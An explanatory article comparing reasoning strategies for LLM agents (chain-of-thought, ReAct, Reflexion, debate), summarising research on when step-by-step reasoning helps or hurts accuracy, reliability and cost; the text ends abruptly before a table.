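# Choosing a reasoning strategy for LLM agents: chain-of-thought, ReAct, Reflexion and debate compared

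## What are the strategies, and what does it mean to choose among them?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that reads text and continues it. An LLM agent is a program that calls such a model, usually many times, and gives it tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter to complete multi-step tasks. The agent's reasoning strategy is the procedure that organises those calls. The program can ask for an answer immediately, ask for intermediate steps first, let the model look things up as it goes, make it try again after a failure, or have several copies debate. Researchers introduced most of these strategies in 2022 and 2023 and typically tested each on tasks that suited it, as Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Select-then-Solve*. No strategy works best on every task, so anyone building an agent has to choose one or build a system that chooses.

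### Calls, tokens, tools and agents

A call is one request to the model and the response to it. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the response is produced. The server splits the incoming text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each into an integer. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a likely one, appends it to the text, and repeats this for the next token, so a 200-token response takes 200 passes. The weights, the billions of numbers used in the computation, are set in training and don't change during a call.

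Because the weights stay fixed, a program influences the model mainly through the text it sends. A strategy is a policy for what to put in each call, how many calls to make, and what to do with the output. The same model can therefore run under many strategies.

Tools also work through text. The model cannot run a search itself, so it writes a structured block that names a tool and its arguments. The surrounding program, called the harness or scaffold, parses the block, runs the tool and puts the result into the next call to the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests the harness and the model together.

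Zhou and colleagues write a strategy as a function, $\hat{y} = \mathcal{P}(\text{LLM}, q, \mathcal{T})$, which takes a model, a question $q$ and a set of tools $\mathcal{T}$ and returns an answer. Their study kept the model and the shared code constant and varied $\mathcal{P}$, but it did not fully separate reasoning from tools. Direct answering and chain-of-thought had no tools, while ReAct had web search and code execution, on the grounds that people don't use ReAct without tools. That choice is fair, but when ReAct beats chain-of-thought in their results, the gain reflects both its loop and its access to search.

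### One invented question, six strategies

In this invented example, a ferry that holds 240 people must evacuate everyone from the fictional island of Tarnsey. The question is how many crossings it needs, going by the latest census. Suppose that census, available online, counts 9,130 people, but the model would use an older figure of 8,900 if it didn't look up the population. Since 9,130 / 240 is about 38.04, the right answer is 39. A model could easily get this wrong by using the old population or by rounding down, which would leave the last few people behind.

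| Strategy | What might happen | Model calls | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The model writes a number at once, from the old population and without rounding up. | 1 | 37 |
| Chain-of-thought (CoT) | The model writes out 8,900 / 240 = 37.08, notes that a part-load needs its own crossing, and rounds up. | 1 | 38 |
| ReAct | Thought: the current census is needed. Action: search. Observation: 9,130. Thought: 38.04, so round up. | 2 | 39 |
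| Reflexion | A first attempt finds 9,130 but rounds down to 38. A scheduling program rejects the plan because ten people are still on the island. The model writes itself a lesson about part-loads and tries again. | 5 | 39 |
| Debate | Three instances answer 37, 38 and 38 from memory. Each reads the others' arguments, the first gives way on rounding, and a vote follows. | 6 | 38 |
| Internal debate | One response contains a case for 37, a case for 38 and a verdict. | 1 | 38 |

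The example shows which mistakes each procedure could catch, though a real model might slip at any of these steps or get everything right on the first try. Debate can fix the rounding error, but not the census figure if every debater relies on the same outdated one. Debaters with a search tool could fix both, but that would be a different version of debate, with different resource requirements.

Each strategy's name covers versions that differ a good deal. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) define a thought as an action that adds text for later steps to use, but doesn't change anything in the outside world or return an observation. For questions of fact, their agent could also search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer. They taught the format to PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, through handwritten worked examples. Zhou and colleagues' version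 of ReAct instead uses a few sentences of instructions and a general web search.

Debate has at least two forms, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines formally. In peer debate, several instances answer independently, then revise over one or more rounds after reading each other's answers, and an aggregator takes the most frequent final answer. In judged debate, one instance proposes a solution, another opposes it, they exchange rebuttals, and a judge reads the transcript and decides. In internal debate, one model writes the opposing arguments as successive passages of a single response, each written with everything before it in view.

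Self-consistency is the natural comparison for debate because it also generates several answers, but without any discussion between them. The method, from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), starts with a CoT prompt and samples several different reasoning paths, whereas ordinary decoding would follow only the most likely one. It then discards the paths and keeps the most common answer. On the Tarnsey question, this would probably filter out an occasional rounding error and return 38 very consistently.

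### Model, effort and strategy

Strategy, model and reasoning effort are separate choices. Changing the model changes the weights and the price per token. Effort is a setting sent with the request, and the model is trained to respond to it. According to Anthropic, it governs how long Claude thinks, how many files it reads, how much it verifies and how far it goes before checking in with the user. In Anthropic's example, one prompt produces roughly seven times as many tokens at high effort as at low. OpenAI's current documentation lists levels from "none" to "max", though the available range depends on the model. The strategy is part of the harness, and in principle any strategy can run with any model at any effort level.

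In practice these strategies overlap. A reasoning model produces a long chain of thought by default, so "direct answering" with such a model only means that the prompt doesn't say how to reason. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set effort to "none", so its reasoning can't be turned off. Some of the company's models also think between tool calls, which is close to ReAct without the ReAct prompt. A 2022 experiment that added CoT to a model compared written reasoning with none. Repeating it on a current reasoning model would only test the effect of an extra instruction, since the model reasons either way, and there is no strong reason to expect the same result.

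*Fast, Slow, and Tool-augmented Thinking for LLMs* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the choice of strategy into whether to think briefly or at length and whether to rely on the model's own knowledge or on outside sources. Squaring 10 needs neither long reasoning nor outside sources. Working out which weekday falls 100 days after a Wednesday needs some steps, and summarising last month's papers needs a search. This framework covers direct answering, CoT and ReAct well, but it fits Reflexion and debate less well because it does not treat feedback on a failed attempt or the number of agents as separate choices.

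Systems also differ in who or what chooses the strategy, and when. A developer can fix one strategy for all tasks. A separate component called a router can assign a strategy to each task before the attempt begins, or the model itself can pick one. An agent can also start with one strategy and switch if that one works poorly.

### Reflexion is not self-critique

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has a model retry a task using lessons from its failed attempts. An actor, itself running CoT or ReAct, attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, the model reads the transcript and the score and writes a short lesson about what went wrong. The lesson goes into a memory, which usually holds one to three lessons, and the actor tries again with the memory in its prompt. The loop stops when the evaluator passes an attempt or the retries run out.

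Self-critique has no such evaluator, so the model reviews and revises its own answer with no outside signal that anything is wrong. The best-known example is *Self-Refine* (2023), in which one model writes an answer, then comments on it and rewrites it over several passes. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) explains the difference using the formal theory of belief revision, in which an agent revises because it has received information that conflicts with its earlier beliefs. Asking a model to look again supplies no such information. In the Tarnsey example, the scheduling program's rejection is new information. Without that rejection, the model rereads "38" and may well approve it.

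How to interpret Reflexion's results depends on where the evaluator gets its verdict. In its question-answering experiments, a program compared each answer with the true one and let the agent retry only the failures. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, object that this prevents the agent from revising correct answers into wrong ones, so the score can hardly fall. The 2023 models they tested gained accuracy with that help and lost accuracy without it. Outside a benchmark, nobody has the true answer to hand, but a working agent can still get feedback from a compiler error or a failed test.

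So even "Reflexion" is too coarse a label. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts Reflexion's question-answering experiments under "oracle" feedback, which uses the true answers, and its games and coding experiments under external tools. Some of Shinn and colleagues' variants are borderline because an LLM did the evaluating or the model wrote its own unit tests, which moves Reflexion somewhat closer to self-critique. *Self-Refine* also has a borderline case, a side experiment that relied on outside knowledge of which answers were wrong and revised only those.

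Inconsistent naming makes this worse. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) separates external feedback from feedback that the model generates, and puts Self-Refine in the second group. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) includes Reflexion itself in its discussion of correction without external signals. Zhou and colleagues cite the Reflexion paper for their "Reflection" strategy, but their prompts ask the model to examine its own answer and reply "SATISFACTORY" if it finds no error. The model can search and run code, but it receives no outside verdict on its answer. The "Reflection" workflow in Li and colleagues' study also lacks one. A poor score for "Reflection" in these two studies is therefore evidence about self-critique, but very weak evidence about Reflexion.

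### Accuracy, cost and pass^k

Accuracy is the share of tasks that an agent solves. Most papers run each task once, but accuracy varies from run to run because models pick tokens partly at random. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software issues. Single-run accuracy varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. A lead of two or three points for one strategy over another may therefore be noise.

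Cost here means tokens, including the reasoning tokens that the user never sees, which OpenAI bills as output. Loops use many tokens partly because each new call has to include the history of the earlier ones. Call counts give a rough idea of how much the strategies differ. In Zhou and colleagues' set-up, direct answering and CoT take one call, ReAct takes up to 15, and "Reflection" takes up to 45.

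*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k to measure reliability. It is the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability θ, pass^k for that task is θ^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time therefore has a 0.9^4 ≈ 66% chance of succeeding four times in a row. By contrast, pass@k is the chance that at least one run succeeds, which for the same agent over four runs is 99.99%. Which measure matters depends on whether someone can check the attempts and keep a good one.

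For a whole benchmark, pass^k is an average over tasks, so it can be higher than the average accuracy raised to the power k. If half the tasks always succeed and half succeed 80% of the time, accuracy is 90% and pass^4 is about 70%. Raising 90% to the fourth power gives 66%, which is the lowest pass^4 possible at that accuracy and occurs only when every task is equally hard. In the τ-bench tests, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks in a single run and about 25% in all eight runs. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, only about 2% would have been solved in all eight, so the model must have been far more reliable on some tasks than on others.

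Measuring pass^k requires running each task repeatedly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Zhou and colleagues budgeted one run for each combination of task, model and strategy, so their comparison reports accuracy and cost but not pass^k.

### The benchmarks that recur

- HumanEval: write a Python function from a description; unit tests decide whether it works.
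- MATH500: mathematics problems that take a derivation of several steps.
- AIME: harder problems from an American mathematics competition, with numerical answers.
- MMLU: multiple-choice questions across a broad range of academic subjects.
- HotpotQA: questions whose answers require combining two or more Wikipedia passages.
- GAIA: questions for a general assistant that call for web search and other tools.
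- ALFWorld: a household simulated in text, where the agent has to find, move, heat or cool objects.

Studies often run only part of a benchmark. Zhou and colleagues used 100 HumanEval tasks and 50 from GAIA, so one GAIA task changes the GAIA score by two percentage points.

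## When does step-by-step reasoning help, and when does it hurt?

Chain-of-thought helps most on problems that take a series of exact operations, such as arithmetic, algebra and formal logic. It usually makes little difference to accuracy on questions of fact or common sense, and it lowers accuracy substantially on a few kinds of task. Much of the evidence comes from models that reasoned mainly when prompted to.

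### Why written steps can help

A model computes each token by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers. A layer handles every position in the text in parallel but has to wait for the layer below it, so the depth of the stack limits how many operations can build on one another in one pass. A harder question doesn't add layers. Writing out steps gets around this limit because each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write the process as

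$$f^{0}(x) = x, \qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^{k}(x) \cdot f(f^{k}(x)),$$

where $f$ maps a text to its next token, the dot joins two pieces of text, and $k$ counts the steps. The model can use each written token as a kind of recurrent state, meaning a record of how far the computation has got.

Suppose a model has to give the final order of five numbered cups after a series of swaps between pairs. To answer at once, it has to combine all the swaps within its fixed number of layers. If it writes down the order after every swap, each step needs only the last order and the next swap. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained transformers (the type of network behind LLMs) on four tasks, including one that combined rearrangements like these. On the three tasks that seem to require serial work, networks without written steps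 needed many layers or failed, while networks with written steps needed only a few layers.

The benefit also depends on how the number of steps grows with the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that the model gains very little if the growth is only logarithmic. If the growth is proportional, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, which (under standard conjectures) a transformer that answers at once cannot do. For a list of 1,000 swaps, logarithmic growth means roughly 10 written steps and proportional growth roughly 1,000, so a sentence or two of reasoning probably won't be enough for an inherently serial problem. These theorems describe what some setting of the weights could compute under idealised assumptions. They don't show that any trained model has such weights.

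Chain-of-thought prompting dates from January 2022, when Wei, Wang and colleagues published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight solved examples in the prompt, each with its steps written out. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models compared with examples that gave only answers. Models well below 100 billion parameters gained nothing, and even the large ones gained little or lost accuracy on problems that take a single operation.

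Two of their control experiments fit the account above well. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra tokens but no intermediate results. In the other, it wrote the reasoning after the answer, too late to affect it. Both did about as well as no reasoning, so the benefit seems to depend on the model writing useful intermediate results before it answers.

### How an early error spreads

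The same mechanism carries mistakes forward. A model conditions on its own earlier text, right or wrong, and cannot delete a token. If each step is right with probability $p$, and nothing later repairs a mistake, a chain of $n$ steps is entirely right with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, a 50-step chain is entirely right only about 61% of the time. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had led the model LaMDA to a wrong answer and judged 46% of them correct except for a minor mistake, such as a calculation error or one missing step.

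A model can also anchor on an answer it gave too soon. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, show this with a problem about mixing two fruit drinks after spilling a litre of one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct opened with "16 liters", then worked through the quantities and reached the correct total of 15. It then subtracted the spilled litre a second time and, after more calculations, reaffirmed 16.

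The $p^n$ formula underestimates the accuracy of reasoning models, which do repair some mistakes. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes their reasoning as a loop of proposing a path, developing it, and checking or revising it. Even so, accuracy often rises and then falls as the chain gets longer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reviews two explanations for long chains that end in wrong answers. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to errors that accumulate with each step, and find that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. Wang and colleagues found that wrong answers came with 225% more tokens and far more switching between approaches, because models abandoned promising approaches too early. On the second explanation, the extra length is partly a result of reasoning that was already going wrong.

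### Where the gains are

The broadest evidence on prompted CoT comes from Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences for experiments that compared CoT with direct answering, and found 1,218 comparisons in 110 papers. CoT raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking the state of an object), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, the average was 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without. They don't count this 0.7-point difference as a success for CoT, because CoT uses more computation, and a fairer baseline could use the same amount to generate, for example, several direct answers.

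Published papers may favour tasks on which CoT works, so the team also tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. The largest gain for any one model was 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, while commonsense and reading-comprehension questions showed almost no difference. On datasets testing knowledge, common sense or informal reasoning, CoT produced a statistically significant gain in 59 of 182 model-dataset pairs. Nearly half of those gains were on MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, which contain some mathematics.

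The researchers split MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with the sign accounted for up to 95% of the gain from CoT, and on the rest, accuracy was almost the same with or without CoT. This is strong evidence about where CoT helps, but a router can't directly use the equals sign as a rule, because the sign may appear only in the response, after the model has already done the reasoning.

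Sprague and colleagues then asked which part of the work CoT improves. They had models turn mathematics and logic problems into a formal plan, such as a Python program, and compared three ways of carrying it out: answering directly from the plan, working through it with CoT, or running it in an outside solver. Having a plan explained little of CoT's advantage. Most of the advantage came from carrying out the steps and tracking intermediate values, which the outside solver usually did even better. An agent with a code interpreter therefore has a strong alternative to CoT on the tasks where CoT helps most.

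The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and nearly all of the datasets have short or multiple-choice answers. The study barely covers long-horizon planning, which is a large part of what agents do.

### Tasks where reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for cases where CoT hurts performance. They took six tasks on which psychologists have found that people do worse when they put their thinking into words, and adapted them for language models. CoT substantially lowered performance on three of the six.

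The first was an artificial grammar task. The model saw 15 letter strings generated by hidden rules and had to judge whether a new string followed the same rules. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% with direct answers to 64.4% with CoT, where guessing gives 50%. Claude 3 Opus lost 8 points, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change. The paper's most quoted figure is a 36.3-point gap between OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and GPT-4o answering directly. This gap is weaker evidence than the GPT-4o result because it compares two different models.

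In the second task, the models saw a photograph of a person and then had to pick out the photograph of the same person from a set of faces that all fit the same verbal description. All six vision models scored lower with CoT, though one model's drop could have been due to chance. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.

The third task best shows how reasoning can go wrong. Models learned to sort ten vehicles into two classes, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the class 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes through the list on average when it answered directly, and 12.5 with CoT. Its accuracy with CoT stuck at about eight vehicles in ten, which is what relying on the 80% feature would give. When the prompt explicitly told the model to match licence plates, CoT did as well as direct answering, so the harm came from looking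 for a general rule in a task that rewarded simple recall, rather than from writing out the reasoning.

Results on the other three tasks were mixed. With CoT, GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting logical contradictions rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one dataset, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. CoT made no significant difference to a question about tilting cups of water. It mostly helped models choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features, which people do badly because they can't hold all the features in mind. Because Liu and colleagues picked tasks they expected to cause trouble, their results show that CoT can do serious harm but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

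Longer reasoning can lower accuracy on some tasks, even for models that reason by default. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models trivial counting questions (an apple and an orange, how many fruits?) padded with irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4 got almost all of them right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% when it reasoned at length. DeepSeek R1 dropped from 70% to 30% with five distractors. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

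Claude's drop is stronger evidence than DeepSeek's that longer reasoning hurts accuracy. Claude's accuracy fell when the experimenters asked for more reasoning, so the request probably caused the fall. DeepSeek's large drop appeared only when they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length, and in that design a long chain may just be a sign that the run was going wrong. Their logic puzzle results suggest that this happens, because asking for more reasoning raised accuracy in several models and had no clear effect in others, yet among five attempts made without that request, the longer ones were less accurate in most models.

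Several 2026 studies switch a model's built-in thinking on and off, and their results don't divide neatly into symbolic and non-symbolic tasks:

- In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), thinking improved fine-grained emotion labelling in 12 of 14 comparisons. On simpler judgements of positive or negative sentiment, it lowered the score in 36–57% of comparisons.
- In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really wants and hurt on some questions about everyday physics.
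- In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on single characters, Gemma4-31B scored about the same either way, and Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking when the prompt included one example. Scores were already near the ceiling on several tasks, which left thinking little room to help.
- In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which uses data from schoolwork, the thinking version of a Qwen3 model was 3.4 points better at judging how well a question separates strong pupils from weak ones. It was 7.7 points worse at predicting the most common wrong answer. The two versions also had different training, so thinking may not explain the whole gap.

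Using step-by-step reasoning only for mathematics and logic is still a sensible default, although the emotion result in particular is hard to reconcile with that rule. *Post-Reasoning* (2026), drawing on a benchmark called OptimalThinkingBench, lists algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games among the tasks that benefit from reasoning, and simple factual retrieval among those that don't. A developer whose task falls outside these groups should test it with and without reasoning. Testing is especially important for code, where CoT has helped some models and hurt others.

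Reasoning can also lead an agent to skip a tool it should use. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes runs in which a model did a calculation incorrectly in its reasoning instead of calling the code tool, which it used correctly with thinking off. In another case, the model reasoned that a web document must be inaccessible and gave up without searching. These individual cases don't show how common the problem is.

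### Higher averages, less consistency

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compares the prompt "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer without explanation. It tests both on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and repeats every question 25 times to separate average accuracy from consistency.

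Among five models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy most for Gemini 2.0 Flash (13.5 points) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (11.7). The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. With the prompt, responses took 35–600% longer, or about 5 to 15 extra seconds.

With CoT, the share of questions that a model got right in all 25 trials rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't change significantly for GPT-4o, and fell significantly for the other three models, including by 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Average accuracy can rise while this share falls if CoT helps on hard questions but occasionally causes errors on easy ones. Suppose CoT raises accuracy on a hard question from 40% to 70% and lowers it on an easy one from 100% to 96%. Average accuracy rises from 70% to 83%, but the chance of getting the easy question right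 25 times in a row drops from 100% to 0.96^25, or about 36%. A developer who runs the same routine task thousands of times without checking the results may therefore be better off without CoT.

Scores for the three reasoning models in the study changed much less. The step-by-step prompt raised o3-mini's score by 2.9 points and o4-mini's by 3.1, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3. It also reduced the share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash always got right by 13.1 points. Responses took 20–80% (about 10 to 20 seconds) longer, which isn't worth a gain of about three points at most.

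### The reasoning and the instruction to reason

The reasoning models in that study reasoned under both prompts, so these small effects don't mean that reasoning has stopped being useful. With the older models, "answer directly" suppressed reasoning that many would have done unprompted. When Meincke and colleagues gave no instruction, most models wrote a short chain of thought anyway. Part of CoT's apparent benefit over direct answering therefore reflects the harm from telling the model not to think.

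Pushkin and colleagues isolate the instruction more cleanly. They gave three small models from 2024 the GSM8K problems with no instruction at all, with "Let's think step by step" at the start of the response, and with worked examples in the manner of Wei and colleagues. Accuracy was as follows (for worked examples, the table gives the best of all the versions tried):

| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Worked examples from the dataset |
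|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B (specialised in mathematics) | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

The phrase raised Llama's score by 14 points, because Llama sometimes gave an answer before working through the steps, as in the fruit-drink problem. It added only 2.3 points for the other two models, which already tended to write out their steps. Mathstral did clearly worse with worked examples than with no help. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that the examples distract the model, because it has to copy their style and format while solving the problem. In their comparison, the scoring method also affected the results. With one worked example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the dataset's own format and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked for the final number, so almost all of the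 apparent failure was due to formatting.

All three models are small by current standards, and GSM8K is easy for today's best models, so the exact figures won't apply to them. The direction of the effect probably will, because a generic instruction to reason can add less when a model already reasons reliably without one.

### What providers now advise

Anthropic and OpenAI both treat the effort setting as the main control over reasoning. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, current as of December 2026, recommends that developers set the effort level first and add instructions only if the model still thinks too much or too little. Thinking is adaptive, so Claude decides on each request whether to think and for how long. At low effort it skips thinking on simple tasks, and at the highest level it can think without a length constraint. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, developers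 can't turn thinking off on several models, including Claude Opus 5.5, though these models may still answer easy queries directly.

Wording still has some influence on how much a model thinks. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding." to messages that need planning and "Answer directly without deliberating." to routine ones. The second phrase doesn't work reliably on Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. In Anthropic's tests, it failed to stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above. Researchers who use such a phrase to create a "direct answering" condition may therefore be comparing two kinds of reasoning, and they should check the thinking-token count before interpreting the result.

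OpenAI's advice has changed with its models. The company told users of its early reasoning models, the o-series, to avoid "think step by step" prompts, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* instead recommends encouraging that model, whose default reasoning effort is "none", to think or outline its steps before answering. Both recommendations make sense because only GPT-5.4 at its default setting needs a prompt to start reasoning. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends describing the desired outcome and leaving out step-by-step process guidance "unless the exact path matters". Such guidance differs from asking a model to think, because a prescribed procedure can force the model down a worse path than the one it would have found.

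Reasoning effort affects cost, which accuracy comparisons don't measure. In one sample response in Anthropic's documentation, 312 of the 348 billed output tokens were thinking. Changing the effort level partway through a conversation can also invalidate the prompt cache, the stored copy of earlier text that makes repeated calls cheaper. In Anthropic's demonstration, switching from medium to low effort made the server reprocess 3,546 tokens. An agent that adjusts its effort at every step could lose some of its savings, so Anthropic recommends keeping one level per conversation. For exceptions, it suggests a per-message effort change (a beta feature on some models) or a short instruction.

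## When should an agent act while it reasons?

An agent should act when its next step depends on information it can't get by reasoning alone, such as the contents of a file or the latest census figures. ReAct, the best-known way of mixing reasoning with tool use, produced large gains on interactive tasks in its original tests, but none on questions that require combining several facts. Later experiments give clearer evidence for the value of acting than for that of writing a thought before each action.

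### The ReAct loop, step by step

On the Tarnsey ferry question, a ReAct agent would work like this:

1. The program sends the model the question, along with instructions or worked examples that show the format and the available tools.
2. The model writes a thought (it needs the current census) and an action, such as `search[Tarnsey]`. The program has to cut the model off here, because a model that carries on writing could make up the search result.
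3. The program parses the action, which means matching the text to a command it accepts and extracting the argument. It then runs the tool.
4. The program adds the result to the text as an observation and calls the model again with the whole history.
5. The loop ends when the model writes `finish[39]` or reaches a step limit.

Yao and colleagues describe the agent as a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which picks an action $a_t$ given the context $c_t$, the record of everything so far. ReAct enlarges the set of actions from $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all possible texts. A thought $\hat{a}_t$ from $\mathcal{L}$ only extends the context to $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, so it can help only by making better actions more likely later.

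ReAct's search tool was weak. It returned the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page whose title exactly matched the search, or five similar titles if no such page existed. The agent could take at most seven steps per question on HotpotQA and five on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. Hardly any of its correct answers took that many steps, so a higher limit would not have helped.

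The way an agent's output is parsed can decide its score. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld, the simulated household, with every prompt tested, because it put a justification before each action and the parser rejected the whole line.

Current agents run almost the same loop, but with structured tool calls in a format the model learned in training. The loop usually ends when the model answers without calling a tool. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026), for example, describes a ReAct agent in which the model determines when it has enough information.

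### What the original experiments found

Yao and colleagues tested PaLM-540B in 2022. Their "actions only" agent used ReAct's worked examples with the thoughts deleted. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Direct answering | CoT | Actions only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 28.7 | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| FEVER | 57.1 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| ALFWorld (best of six prompts) | – | – | 45 | 71 |
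| WebShop | – | – | 30.1 | 40.0 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than answering directly. It had a modest advantage on FEVER, where self-consistency with 21 samples scored within half a point of it without searching. Its large gains were on ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. An agent can't do either task without acting, so these gains measure the value of adding thoughts to actions.

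ReAct's 71% on ALFWorld came from the best of six prompts, and the average was 57%. Even the worst ReAct prompt, at 48%, beat both the best actions-only prompt and BUTLER, an agent that solved 37% after training on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task. On WebShop, human experts succeeded on 59.6% of tasks, still well ahead of ReAct.

To explain the HotpotQA result, the researchers read 200 transcripts, 50 with right answers and 50 with wrong ones for each strategy. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of CoT's failures and none of ReAct's. But faulty reasoning caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of CoT's. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that found nothing useful. In one frequent ReAct reasoning error, the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Most of the remaining failures, for both strategies, were correct answers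 that didn't match the official wording.

Multiplying these shares by each strategy's failure rate gives a rough rate for each kind of error over all questions. CoT failed on about 40% of all questions because it invented facts and on another 11% because of faulty reasoning. ReAct failed on about 34% because of faulty reasoning and 17% because of bad searches. Both totals are about 51%, so ReAct replaced invented facts with bad searches and more faulty reasoning, without reducing the number of errors. ReAct may still be worth using, since a failed search is visible in the transcript and an invented fact often isn't. A better search tool should also help ReAct but can't help CoT, which doesn't search.

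### Do the thoughts cause the gain?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, challenged the idea that alternating thoughts with actions makes ReAct work. They changed the worked examples in the ALFWorld prompt and left everything else alone. In one version they moved all the thoughts to the start of each example. In another they replaced the thoughts with a placebo, a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step. The same team's 2025 paper added an actions-only agent. It reports these success rates, in per cent:

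| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (0613) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Actions only | 34.3 | 44 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

All three OpenAI models did better with thoughts at the start than between actions, and GPT-4 did far better with no thoughts. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that neither the position nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's success.

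That conclusion is too broad for Claude 3 Opus, which lost 13 points without thoughts and 27 with the placebo. GPT-4 and Claude attempted only 60 tasks each, so each score has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. The 13-point loss could be due to chance, but the 27-point loss probably isn't. The team repeated the experiment on WebShop, but every model scored below 10% with every prompt, and those scores were too low to tell the prompts apart.

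The agent acted and read the results in every version, so these experiments provide no evidence against acting. They also took place in a household that changes only when the agent does something, which makes a plan written at the start unusually reliable.

Success rates fell most when both examples came from another type of household task (the last row of the table), even though the tasks share most of their actions. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one object and the task involved two. Verma and colleagues conclude that the model copies the examples and does little reasoning. The drop isn't specific to ReAct. When all the thoughts came at the start, using examples from another type of task also cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate, from 46.6% to 10.4%, so the weakness probably lies in how these models learned from examples in general.

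Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, found that thoughts helped on average. On 134 ALFWorld tasks, an agent that wrote thoughts beat one told to output only actions with all four models they tested:

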